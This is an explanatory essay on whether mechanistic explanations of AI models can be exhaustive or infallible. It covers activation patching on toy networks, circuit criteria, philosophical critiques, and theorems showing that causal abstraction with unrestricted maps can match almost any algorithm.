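# Whether an explanation of an AI model's internal mechanism can be exhaustive or infallible, and how to state its limits

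## What an explanation of a model's mechanism claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the internal parts of a neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. It produces mechanistic explanations, which are simplified accounts of which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and how. People who build or oversee AI systems would like to rely on these explanations, for instance to find out whether a model that refuses dangerous requests will still refuse them when they take an untried form. How far they can rely on an explanation depends on how much it covers and how firmly the evidence for it rules out a mistake.

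Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it and record every intermediate result of its calculations. Yet, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, even the developers almost never understand how it does what it does. They design a training procedure that sets the numbers, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. For example, one small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Researchers could read all its numbers from the start, but they worked out only in retrospect that it used a Fourier transform.

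An explanation of a model's mechanism has to provide understanding that a list of the model's numbers doesn't, and it does this largely by leaving most of those numbers out. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing the proposal.

### Neurons, heads, features and circuits

A neuron is a small calculation that multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The weights are fixed by training, while the activations change with every input. A layer is a group of neurons that run side by side and pass their results to the next layer.

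Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token's position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two main kinds of component. Attention heads mostly move information between positions, and each head computes how much every position should draw on the others. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons, transform the information at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components read. GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

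Explaining a model one neuron or attention head at a time works badly, because a single neuron or head often responds to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in a model's activations, often spread over many neurons, that they take to stand for one property of the input or of the computation. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers define "feature" differently, so two who both report a "refusal feature" may be making different claims. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for patterns that both predict a concept and influence what the model does with it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply it to any subspace of the activations and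 leave open whether the subspace means anything.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for choosing the right name to end a sentence. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" over "John".

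### Ablation and activation patching on three neurons

Researchers find out what a part of a model does by interfering with it. For example, a network might have three neurons, A, B and C, and two inputs that are each 0 or 1. A copies the first input and B copies the second. C adds A and B, and the network outputs 1 if the sum reaches C's threshold and 0 otherwise. The network computes "both inputs are 1" if the threshold is 2, and "at least one input is 1" if it is 1.

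Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with an uninformative value, to see what changes. If the inputs are 1 and 1 and we set A to zero, C receives 0 + 1 = 1. That is too little in the "both" network, so the output drops from 1 to 0, while the output of the "either" network stays at 1.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of patching matters. If (1, 1) is the clean input and (0, 0) is the corrupted one, noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, while denoising copies in the other direction to see whether the behaviour returns.

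| Run | Output of the "both" network | Output of the "either" network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input, no interference | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted input, no interference | 0 | 0 |
| Noising A: clean input, A set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising A: corrupted input, A set to 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the "both" network, noising A shows that it matters, but denoising A does not, because B is still 0 and C needs both. In the "either" network, the results are reversed. The same is true of B in each network. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither result implies the other. A researcher who used only noising on the "either" network, one neuron at a time, would conclude that A and B do not matter, though C depends only on them.

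Ablating a component with zeros can also mislead. Suppose A output 5 and 6 instead of 0 and 1, and C's threshold rose by 5 to match. The "either" network would compute the same function as before. But if A is set to zero on the clean input, C receives 0 + 1 = 1 against a threshold of 6, and the output collapses. If A's value from the corrupted input is patched in instead, C receives 5 + 1 = 6 and the output doesn't change. Zeroing A removed the constant 5 that C's threshold had been raised to match, so the collapse had nothing to do with the first input. Wang and colleagues avoid zeros for this reason. They substitute a component's average activation over a reference set of sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but have no repeated name.

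In a language model, the two inputs are prompts, and the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" and measuring whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome" locates the components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the components that process the language, but may miss those that recall the fact. The experiment does not detect components that do the same work on both prompts, and its results do not necessarily apply to kinds of prompts that the researchers did not try.

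### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues define three criteria for scoring a candidate circuit, using the following notation. Let $M$ be the whole model and $S$ the circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average score on the task when the components in $C$ work normally and researchers ablate the rest. For the sentences about Mary and John, the score is how strongly the model favours the right name over the wrong one.

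Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, or the circuit it names, reproduces what the model does under stated tests. The test here is whether $|F(M) - F(S)|$ is small. In the "either" network, on the clean input and with ablated neurons set to zero, the whole network and the circuit made of A and C both score 1. The circuit is therefore perfectly faithful by this test, even though it omits B.

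Completeness is meant to catch this. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(M \setminus K) - F(S \setminus K)|$ should be small, meaning that the model and the circuit should behave alike when both lose the same components. If researchers remove A from both, the model still scores 1 because B can switch C on, but the circuit drops to 0. The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so in a large circuit researchers can test only some of them.

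Minimality guards against including irrelevant components. For every component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of the circuit's other components such that $|F(S \setminus K) - F(S \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large. In the full circuit of A, B and C, removing A alone changes nothing, but removing A after B drops the score from 1 to 0, so A meets the criterion. A neuron with no outgoing connection would fail it whatever else the experimenters removed first.

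A circuit is "complete" in this technical sense if it contains all the components that matter for one behaviour on one set of inputs, so a complete circuit can still leave a lot out.

### Three senses of "exhaustive"

An explanation could be exhaustive by covering every part of the model, every input, or every question anyone could ask about the model. It can do one of these without doing the others. For example, a table of the "either" network's outputs, with 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for the other three input pairs, covers every input and never predicts the wrong output. But it does not mention the neurons, so nobody could use it to work out how many the network has or what ablating A would do.

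If we add the rule that each neuron follows, the account covers every part and every input, and we can use it to answer any question about outputs and ablations. It still doesn't explain why training (if the network was trained) produced a threshold of 1 rather than 2, or what the inputs represent, which might be two smoke detectors.

For language models, researchers mostly do not attempt even the first two. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe comprises 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position and concerns sentences built from 15 templates. They leave the workings of the MLPs for later research. Sharkey and colleagues set a more ambitious target. They define understanding as using knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. Either is enough to meet the definition, and some practical goals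 require covering far fewer than all inputs.

### Infallible, true and well supported

An explanation is infallible when its proponents' evidence rules out its being wrong. A true explanation can therefore be fallible, if the evidence for it is too weak. If someone has seen the "either" network's output only for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and concludes that it computes "either", the conclusion is true, but it is a guess, because "both" fits the two observations equally well.

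Good support doesn't make an explanation infallible either. If the same person tries (1, 0) and gets 1, "both" is ruled out, but "the network copies its first input" fits all three observations. If there are reasons to think copying is unlikely, "either" has decent support but could still be false. Only one table of outputs remains possible once the person has tried the fourth input pair. The explanation is then infallible about that table, provided that the recordings are correct and the network accepts no other inputs. It is still fallible about the neurons, since many arrangements of neurons compute "either".

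Infallibility and exhaustiveness are also separate requirements. A claim about one neuron's activation on one input can be very hard to get wrong because it covers so little.

### Four claims about a part

Most explanations consist of claims about parts, and researchers often run four of them together:

1. The part carries certain information.
2. The part affects the output.
3. The part does this particular job.
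4. Nothing else does it.

Joshi and colleagues consider a model that refuses some requests. If a probe, a simple classifier, learns to predict refusal accurately from the activations of one layer, then that layer carries information about refusal. The model may not use that information, because activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that, as Barez and colleagues note, no later computation uses. If the toy network had a fourth neuron that copied the first input and connected to nothing, a probe would score just as well on it as on A.

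Suppose next that researchers alter the layer's activations and the model refuses more often. This shows that the layer affects the output under the conditions they tried, but it doesn't establish what role the layer plays. Zeroing A in the version with activations of 5 and 6 also changed the output, even though the output had not depended on the first input. In a language model, a vector that induces refusal when researchers add it to the activations may mix several concepts or work through a shortcut that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

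To claim that part of a model does a job is to say what that part computes, which inputs it uses, and which later parts use its output when the model runs without intervention. A demanding way to test such a claim is to check for causal abstraction, which holds when interventions on a simple algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

The claim that nothing else in the model produces the behaviour is a claim about the rest of the model. In the "either" network, A passes on a 1 that switches C on, but so does B, and denoising A does not reveal this. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness as a separate requirement from sufficiency and necessity, one that researchers can meet only by ruling out other pathways. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal, noting that a direction in the activations that steers a model towards or away from refusing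 may be one of several structures involved, with the others still unidentified. Writers can claim uniqueness unintentionally by writing "the circuit for refusal" instead of "a circuit for refusal", because "the" implies that there is only one.

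## Philosophical arguments on whether a simplified account can be complete

Every mechanistic explanation is simpler than the network it describes, and some critics think that this alone makes it wrong. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which discusses models that influence bail, parole and medical decisions. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if its owner keeps it secret. In the usage she criticises, an explanation is a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour.

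If a second model built to explain a black box were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. If people could understand the second model, the original would have been interpretable all along. The explanation of a true black box must therefore differ from it on some inputs.

Rudin concludes that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box it explains. For instance, a judge with one explanation for one defendant cannot tell whether it is among the 10% that are wrong.

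Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe its computation. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks it is entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race, and that the linear model worked because race correlates with age and criminal history.

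### Shorter equivalents and silent accounts

An explanation can predict a program's output exactly without reproducing its steps. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, one at a time. For $n = 100$, it reaches 5,050 after a hundred additions. The formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same answer in three operations, and it works for every other $n$, including values nobody has tried in the program.

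Neural networks can have shorter equivalents too. Give the "either" network two more neurons, D and E, that both copy the first input, and let C add D and subtract E on top of its usual sum of A and B. Because D and E are always equal, they cancel:

$$A + B + D - E = A + B$$

An account that omits D and E predicts the correct output for every input. It goes wrong only when someone interferes with the network. If a researcher ablates D on the input (1, 0), C receives 1 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the output drops from 1 to 0. Nobody would expect this drop from the shorter account, because it leaves out D.

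Rudin accepts that a model may have an exact equivalent that people can understand, but she says the original model would then be interpretable. This makes her conclusion true almost by definition, because if a black box is a model that no human can comprehend, no comprehensible account can match it exactly. The argument doesn't establish which networks are black boxes in this sense. The network that learned modular addition looked incomprehensible until researchers worked out its method. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, restate Rudin's argument more cautiously, concluding that the explanatory model is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Unknown faithfulness is a reason to test the explanatory model, but it doesn't prove that the model contains an error.

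The argument is also strongest against explanations that must give an output for every input, because any output that differs from the model's is an error. A mechanistic explanation can leave something out without being false. For example, "When the first input is 1, A is enough to switch C on" omits B but is true of the original "either" network, whereas "Only A can switch C on" is false. An omission becomes an error when a writer claims, or a reader assumes, that nothing else matters.

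Rudin also sets a very high standard for trust. She writes that if we cannot know for certain that an explanation is correct, we cannot know whether to trust it. Hardly any empirical claim would meet that standard. Her warning still applies to the judge, who needs to know about this particular defendant and isn't helped by an explanation that is right on average.

### Idealizations

An account can even contain deliberate falsehoods, which philosophers of science call idealizations, and still be useful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the false assumption that its particles do not interact. At low pressure and high temperature, the interactions hardly matter. Physicists can check this with the virial equation, which corrects for the interactions term by term, with each term contributing less than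 the one before. At high pressure, the ideal gas law fails and physicists need a different one.

Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, but that nitrogen from farms spread much further. The model therefore attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the simplification was later dropped.

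Both models contain falsehoods, but the gas law distorts something that has almost no effect on the result, while the Dutch model distorted something that did affect it. Sullivan follows the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that a good idealization isolates the factors that make a difference and distorts only the others.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends methods such as LIME by comparing them to idealized scientific models. LIME fits a simple linear equation to a model's behaviour around one decision to find which features of the input mattered most. The equation uses a different algorithm from the model's and sometimes makes different predictions. Fleisher argues that neither fact prevents LIME from providing understanding, because idealized scientific models also misrepresent their targets and still provide it.

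Sullivan accepts the principle but finds that the leading methods often don't meet it. In tests she cites, the best method for ranking features approached only 85% agreement with the model. Other researchers constructed cases in which LIME and a similar method, SHAP, hid the feature that mattered most, which breaks Strevens's rule for idealizations.

Philosophers disagree about what the falsehoods in a simplified account contribute. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) list Angela Potochnik among those who hold that idealizations are valuable for reasons other than accuracy. Others reply that falsehoods only make a model convenient, and that all the understanding comes from its true parts. On either view, people can learn from a partly false account, so an explanation that "must be wrong" can still explain something.

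Mechanistic interpretability also uses idealizations. Wang and colleagues, for instance, use average activations for the components outside the circuit, which treats those components as though they did not respond to the particular names in the sentence. This idealization may be harmless for some sentences but not for others. Researchers can check by running the full model, but checking one kind of sentence does not show that the idealization is harmless for other kinds.

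### How much detail an explanation needs

The most detailed explanation of a network's output is a record of every step in its calculation on one input, and such a record is always available. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the straightforward explanation. For a network $f$, an input $x$ and an output $y$, the record is a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. It leaves out nothing that the network did, and if the recording is correct, it cannot be wrong about that input. But it is close to useless, because a person who has read through billions of multiplications still has little idea what the network will do with the next input.

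Too little detail is also a problem. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, distinguishes real explanations from sketches, which hide crucial details behind "filler terms". An interpretability researcher who writes that a layer "processes" a name, without saying how, has used a filler term. Craver also distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could work, from how-actually explanations, which describe how it does work. His example is Hodgkin and Huxley's mathematical model of the nerve impulse, which was useful to scientists before they had an adequate account of the mechanism.

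According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding that every added detail improves an explanation. He points out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving details out.

Which details matter depends on the question, and it helps to phrase the question as a contrast, such as why the "either" network outputs 1 rather than 0 on the input (1, 0). It does so because A passes on a 1 and C's threshold is 1. The make of the computer chip is irrelevant here, because the output would still be 1 on a different chip. A short account can therefore be complete for one question but not for others, such as why training produced that threshold.

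The precision an explanation needs also depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that someone must choose how to measure precision too. A rough account might be enough for steering a model, but guaranteeing how it will behave requires a much finer one.

### Several accounts of one network

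Even a detailed account may have rivals that fit the evidence equally well. Philosophers of science call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence.

More evidence often settles which of two explanations is right. Suppose one researcher thinks C adds A and B before comparing the result with its threshold of 1, and another thinks C compares only the larger of the two. Both predict the correct output for all four input pairs. If they set A and B to 0.5 each, the sum reaches the threshold but the larger value does not, so the output shows who is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that interpretability researchers have an advantage over other scientists here, because they can measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere.

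But no intervention can rule out some rival explanations. The "either" network outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. If 0 stands for "yes" and 1 for "no", the network answers "yes" only when both inputs are "yes", so it computes "both". Two people can agree about every weight, every activation and the result of every ablation, and still disagree about which of the two functions the network computes. To decide, they have to look at where the inputs come from and how people use the output. Other rival explanations propose different algorithms, and for some small networks researchers have counted how many pass their tests.

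Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless think there is one right explanation to find. A network that generalises (does well on inputs outside its training data) has picked up regularities in that data, and they argue that its internal structure therefore contains an explanation of its behaviour. They call this the ur-explanation and see extracting it as the task of mechanistic interpretability. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the activations $s_i$ it predicts for each layer $i$ match the network's actual activations $x_i$ on a given range of inputs. This is stricter than matching outputs. The formula $n(n+1)/2$ would fail a comparable test as an account of the adding program, because it predicts none of the running totals.

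They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science to argue that researchers can recognise the ur-explanation. According to that argument, scientific theories predict so well that their success would be a miracle if they were not at least approximately true. Likewise, if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm its account of what those activations represent, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

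This is a good reason to think that such an explanation doesn't succeed by chance, but a much weaker reason to think that no other explanation would do as well, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the ur-explanation is unique. The "either" and "both" readings predict the same activations throughout, so whenever one succeeds, the other does too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to establish that an explanation is faithful in their sense.

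### Whether people could understand the explanation

A network could contain an explanation that no human is able to follow. This would happen if it relied on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", which affect what a model does but which nobody can translate into human terms. In their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, they conjecture that alien concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of the systems it covers, while the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions assume that people can take as much time as they need and use memory devices and other tools.

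Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if some version of the principle is true, but they offer no argument that it is true, and they leave it to others to define precisely which systems it covers. Neither version implies that an explanation can be exhaustive. The strong version covers only what is important, which someone has to decide. The weak version could be true of a model even if the one mechanism that people couldn't understand was the one that made the model dangerous.

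Hendrycks and Hiscott take the opposite view in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory might fill a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. They add that the idea that humans can grasp AI reasoning is only an assumption. Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely agree on this last point, since they call the idea a conjecture.

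Limiting an explanation to one paragraph is too strict, however, because people understand complicated things with the help of books, databases and software, without keeping all of it in mind at once. An explanation of how something works also doesn't have to be able to replace it. One page can explain how an encyclopedia is organised without containing any of the articles. In the same way, a short account of how a model retrieves facts doesn't need to list the facts.

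Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer. They argue that much of a model's complexity handles cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in these cases. If so, a compressed account will tend to fail where people most need it, which counts heavily against any claim that it covers every input.

They also cite the field's record. In one study, a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers switched to another dataset. In another, researchers spent months finding components of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that were involved in one task, but these components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Google DeepMind researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The two studies show that an explanation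 can apply much more narrowly than it first appears to, but none of this evidence rules out a better explanation.

As an alternative, the AI Frontiers essay recommends starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule. That may well be more practical, but an account at that level is still a simplification, and its users also need to know which inputs it covers.

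### Cheng's argument from expert systems

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, goes further and offers a proof by contradiction that nobody can fully explain a large language model (LLM). It relies on a comparison with expert systems, a type of AI program popular in the 1980s. Engineers built these by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if–then rules. The proof runs as follows:

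1. Assume that an LLM can be fully explained.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are weaker than LLMs.
5. The rules therefore cannot cover everything the LLM can do, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that the valuable capabilities of LLMs are precisely the ones that readable rules cannot capture.

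The meaning of "expert system" changes between the third and fourth steps of the argument. In the third step, it means any set of readable rules, however long and whatever their source. The historical evidence in the fourth step concerns the systems that engineers actually built, which contained only what specialists could put into words and engineers had time to write down. The failure of those systems tells us little about rules that no specialist knew, such as those that researchers might one day extract from a trained network.

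Cheng comes close to admitting this when he discusses Cook Ding, a character in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi* who carves oxen with a skill he cannot put into words. Cheng writes that a thick enough manual could in theory describe every branch of what the cook does, though nobody could write it in practice. This removes the contradiction and leaves a claim much like Hendrycks and Hiscott's, that a full set of rules would be unmanageably long.

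The conclusion also goes beyond the premises. If readable rules cannot capture everything an LLM does, they miss some of its capabilities, but not necessarily all the valuable ones. By Cheng's own account, expert systems succeeded in certain narrow domains, so rules can capture some valuable capabilities.

Two supporting arguments are no stronger. Cheng argues that any description of a network must lose information because human language and mathematics are discrete while networks are continuous. But the short equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ describes every point on a circle exactly, and digital computers store a network's weights as finite strings of digits. Cheng also argues that LLMs cannot explain themselves because, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently complex formal system cannot fully describe itself. The theorem actually implies that any consistent set of axioms that is rich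 enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. This does not rule out self-description, and programmers have written programs that print their own complete source code.

A more modest version of Cheng's claim holds up. Decades of work on expert systems are good evidence that people cannot match an LLM by writing if–then rules, and therefore that an explanation consisting of a manageable list of such rules will not cover all inputs. Cheng thinks interpretability research should still aim for local understanding and for narrowing the most dangerous blind spots.

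### From the model to the world

Scientists increasingly train networks on data about diseases, proteins or the climate, and then explain the networks in the hope of learning about the things themselves. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model would not be enough for this. They describe the situation as a chain:

$$f \leftarrow h^* \leftarrow g^*$$

Here $f$ is the real phenomenon, $h^*$ is the model that approximates it, and $g^*$ is the explanation that approximates the model. Scientists check whether the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and whether the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works.

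For example, suppose a network forecasts storms very accurately from the position of a barometer's needle, and researchers show by intervening on its activations that the forecasts depend on the needle. This explanation is correct, but the needle does not cause storms. Pushing it would change the forecast without changing the weather. A more accurate network or a more detailed explanation would not reveal that the needle has no effect on the weather. Oh and Jin apply the same point to circuits, which give more information than a ranking of input features, but about the network rather than the weather.

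The example also challenges another use of the "no miracles" argument by Ayonrinde and Jaburi. They reason that the success of neural networks would be miraculous if their representations did not at least approximately correspond to things in the world. The barometer network does represent something real, the needle, but it can predict storms without a model of what causes them. The needle is a good predictor of storms because both depend on air pressure.

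To use a model to explain a real phenomenon, scientists need evidence beyond the model and its explanation. Oh and Jin mention independent theory, findings from systems whose structure is already known, and experiments on the phenomenon itself. With some of this evidence, an explanation of the model can suggest how the phenomenon might work. Scientists then have to test the phenomenon to find out whether it actually works that way.

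## What has been proved about the limits of explanation

Researchers have proved several theorems about explaining networks. The conclusions depend on the theorems' assumptions, which matter because people sometimes quote these theorems as proof that the effort is hopeless. One theorem concerns causal abstraction, in which interventions on a simple algorithm match corresponding interventions on the network. It shows that, under some conditions, nearly any algorithm can meet this standard.

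### Matching an algorithm to a network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates causal abstraction with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. If each object is a 0 or a 1, the input is $(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$, and a natural algorithm has two inner variables. $P$ is 1 if $x_1 = x_2$ and 0 otherwise, and $Q$ is defined the same way for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The algorithm outputs 1 if $P = Q$ and 0 otherwise.

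Geiger and colleagues build a small network for this task by hand. Its first two neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are 0 if $x_1 = x_2$, and otherwise one is 1, so together they can represent $P$. Two more neurons do the same for $Q$, and later neurons compare the two pairs.

To test the match, researchers use interchange interventions, which are activation patching done on the network and the algorithm in parallel. They run both on a base input, but give one variable the value it has on a second input, the source. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the source is (1, 0, 0, 0). On the base, $P = 1$ and $Q = 0$, so the algorithm outputs 0. On the source, $P = 0$. When this value replaces the base value of $P$, $P$ and $Q$ are both 0 and the algorithm outputs 1. In the network, the researchers copy the activations of the first two neurons from the source run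 into the base run. The later neurons now receive activations that signal a mismatch in both pairs, and the network's output also changes to 1.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests on which the algorithm and the network give the same output. For $n$ tests with bases $b_i$ and sources $s_i$,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[N(b_i, s_i) = A(b_i, s_i)\right]$$

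Here $N(b, s)$ is the network's output on $b$ with the chosen activations taken from $s$, and $A(b, s)$ is the algorithm's output on $b$ with the corresponding variable taken from $s$. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The 16 possible inputs make 256 combinations of base and source, and the accuracy for $P$ is 100%.

Another algorithm could compare $x_1$ with $x_3$ and $x_2$ with $x_4$. It gives the same output as the first algorithm on all 16 inputs, because both output 1 exactly when the input contains an even number of ones. But if we let the first two neurons stand for "$x_1 = x_3$", this algorithm agrees with the network on only 128 of the 256 tests, which is no better than guessing. Interventions can therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every input.

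Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons. Suppose one neuron holds $u + v$ and another holds $u - v$. Copying either neuron from the source run changes both variables. But a researcher can add the two activations and halve the sum to get $u$, replace $u$ alone, and convert back. A reversible translation like this is called an alignment map, written $\phi$. The researcher applies $\phi$ to a layer's activations in both runs, replaces the coordinates that stand for the variable with those from the source run, and applies $\phi^{-1}$ so that the network can continue.

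Researchers usually find the map with distributed alignment search, which adjusts $\phi$ until the network and the algorithm agree under intervention as often as possible. Geiger and others had earlier studied a network trained on the task with two pairs. They could not match the variables to groups of neurons, but they found the variables by rotating the activations. A rotation is a linear map, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear, so a researcher can use a far more complicated one.

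### Any algorithm, if the map is free

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
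3. At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that would lead the rest of the network to produce it.
4. The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

The fifth assumption means that "any algorithm" covers only algorithms with the same outputs as the network. If a network adds numbers, the theorem implies that causal abstraction with free maps cannot determine which method of addition the network uses, but it doesn't imply that the network is actually multiplying them.

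The hand-built network shows why the second assumption matters. The sources (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce identical activations in its first layer, so patching from either has the same effect. The rival algorithm predicts different effects, because $x_1 = x_3$ in the first source but not in the second. No map at that layer can match these predictions, because the activations don't distinguish the two sources. Large networks may lose less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that in a transformer with random weights, different inputs almost surely produce different activations, if we ignore numerical rounding.

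The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Because the inputs form a list, the activation patterns that a layer can produce also form a list. In effect, the map gives each pattern a serial number and encodes it in every new coordinate. Anyone who reads a single coordinate can then look up the pattern, trace it to the input and work out the value of any variable in any algorithm.

When a researcher swaps in one coordinate from a source run, the layer holds two conflicting serial numbers. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, so the map's designer can choose which activations it translates back to. The serial numbers identify the base and the source, so the designer can calculate what the algorithm would output and choose activations that make the rest of the network output the same thing. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are enough of them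 to keep the map reversible.

The map is therefore a lookup table that already contains the algorithm's result for every intervention. The network contributes only distinct activations and the capacity to produce each output. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. They add that the theorem does not guarantee that such a map could be learned from limited data, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

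### Perfect scores for untrained models

Sutter and colleagues tested flexible maps in practice on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to end a sentence with the right name, as in Wang and colleagues' example about Mary and John. The candidate algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or second of the pair. For the nonlinear maps, the researchers trained small reversible neural networks on a million interventions.

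These maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. Untrained models have random weights and cannot do the task, so they cannot be using this algorithm to do it. These models also violate the fifth assumption, so flexible maps can produce empty matches even where the theorem does not apply. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly on the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, including before the first step, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000.

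In the main experiment by Sutter and colleagues, which produced a perfect score on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, the training and test sentences differed but could contain the same names. When the two sets had no names in common, the researchers could not find a map that worked for the untrained model, while a nonlinear map for the fully trained one still scored 100%. The earlier success on random weights seems to have depended on names in the map's training sentences. A high score on new sentences is therefore weak evidence if they reuse material from the training set.

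Flexible maps sometimes failed. On the task with two pairs, the researchers also tried an algorithm whose only inner variable was a copy of the first object, and accuracy stayed around 50% even with nonlinear maps. When they cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map fitted more than 99% of the smaller set. The map was probably big enough to memorise 1,000 examples but too small to hold the enormous table that the proof describes.

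### Restricting the maps

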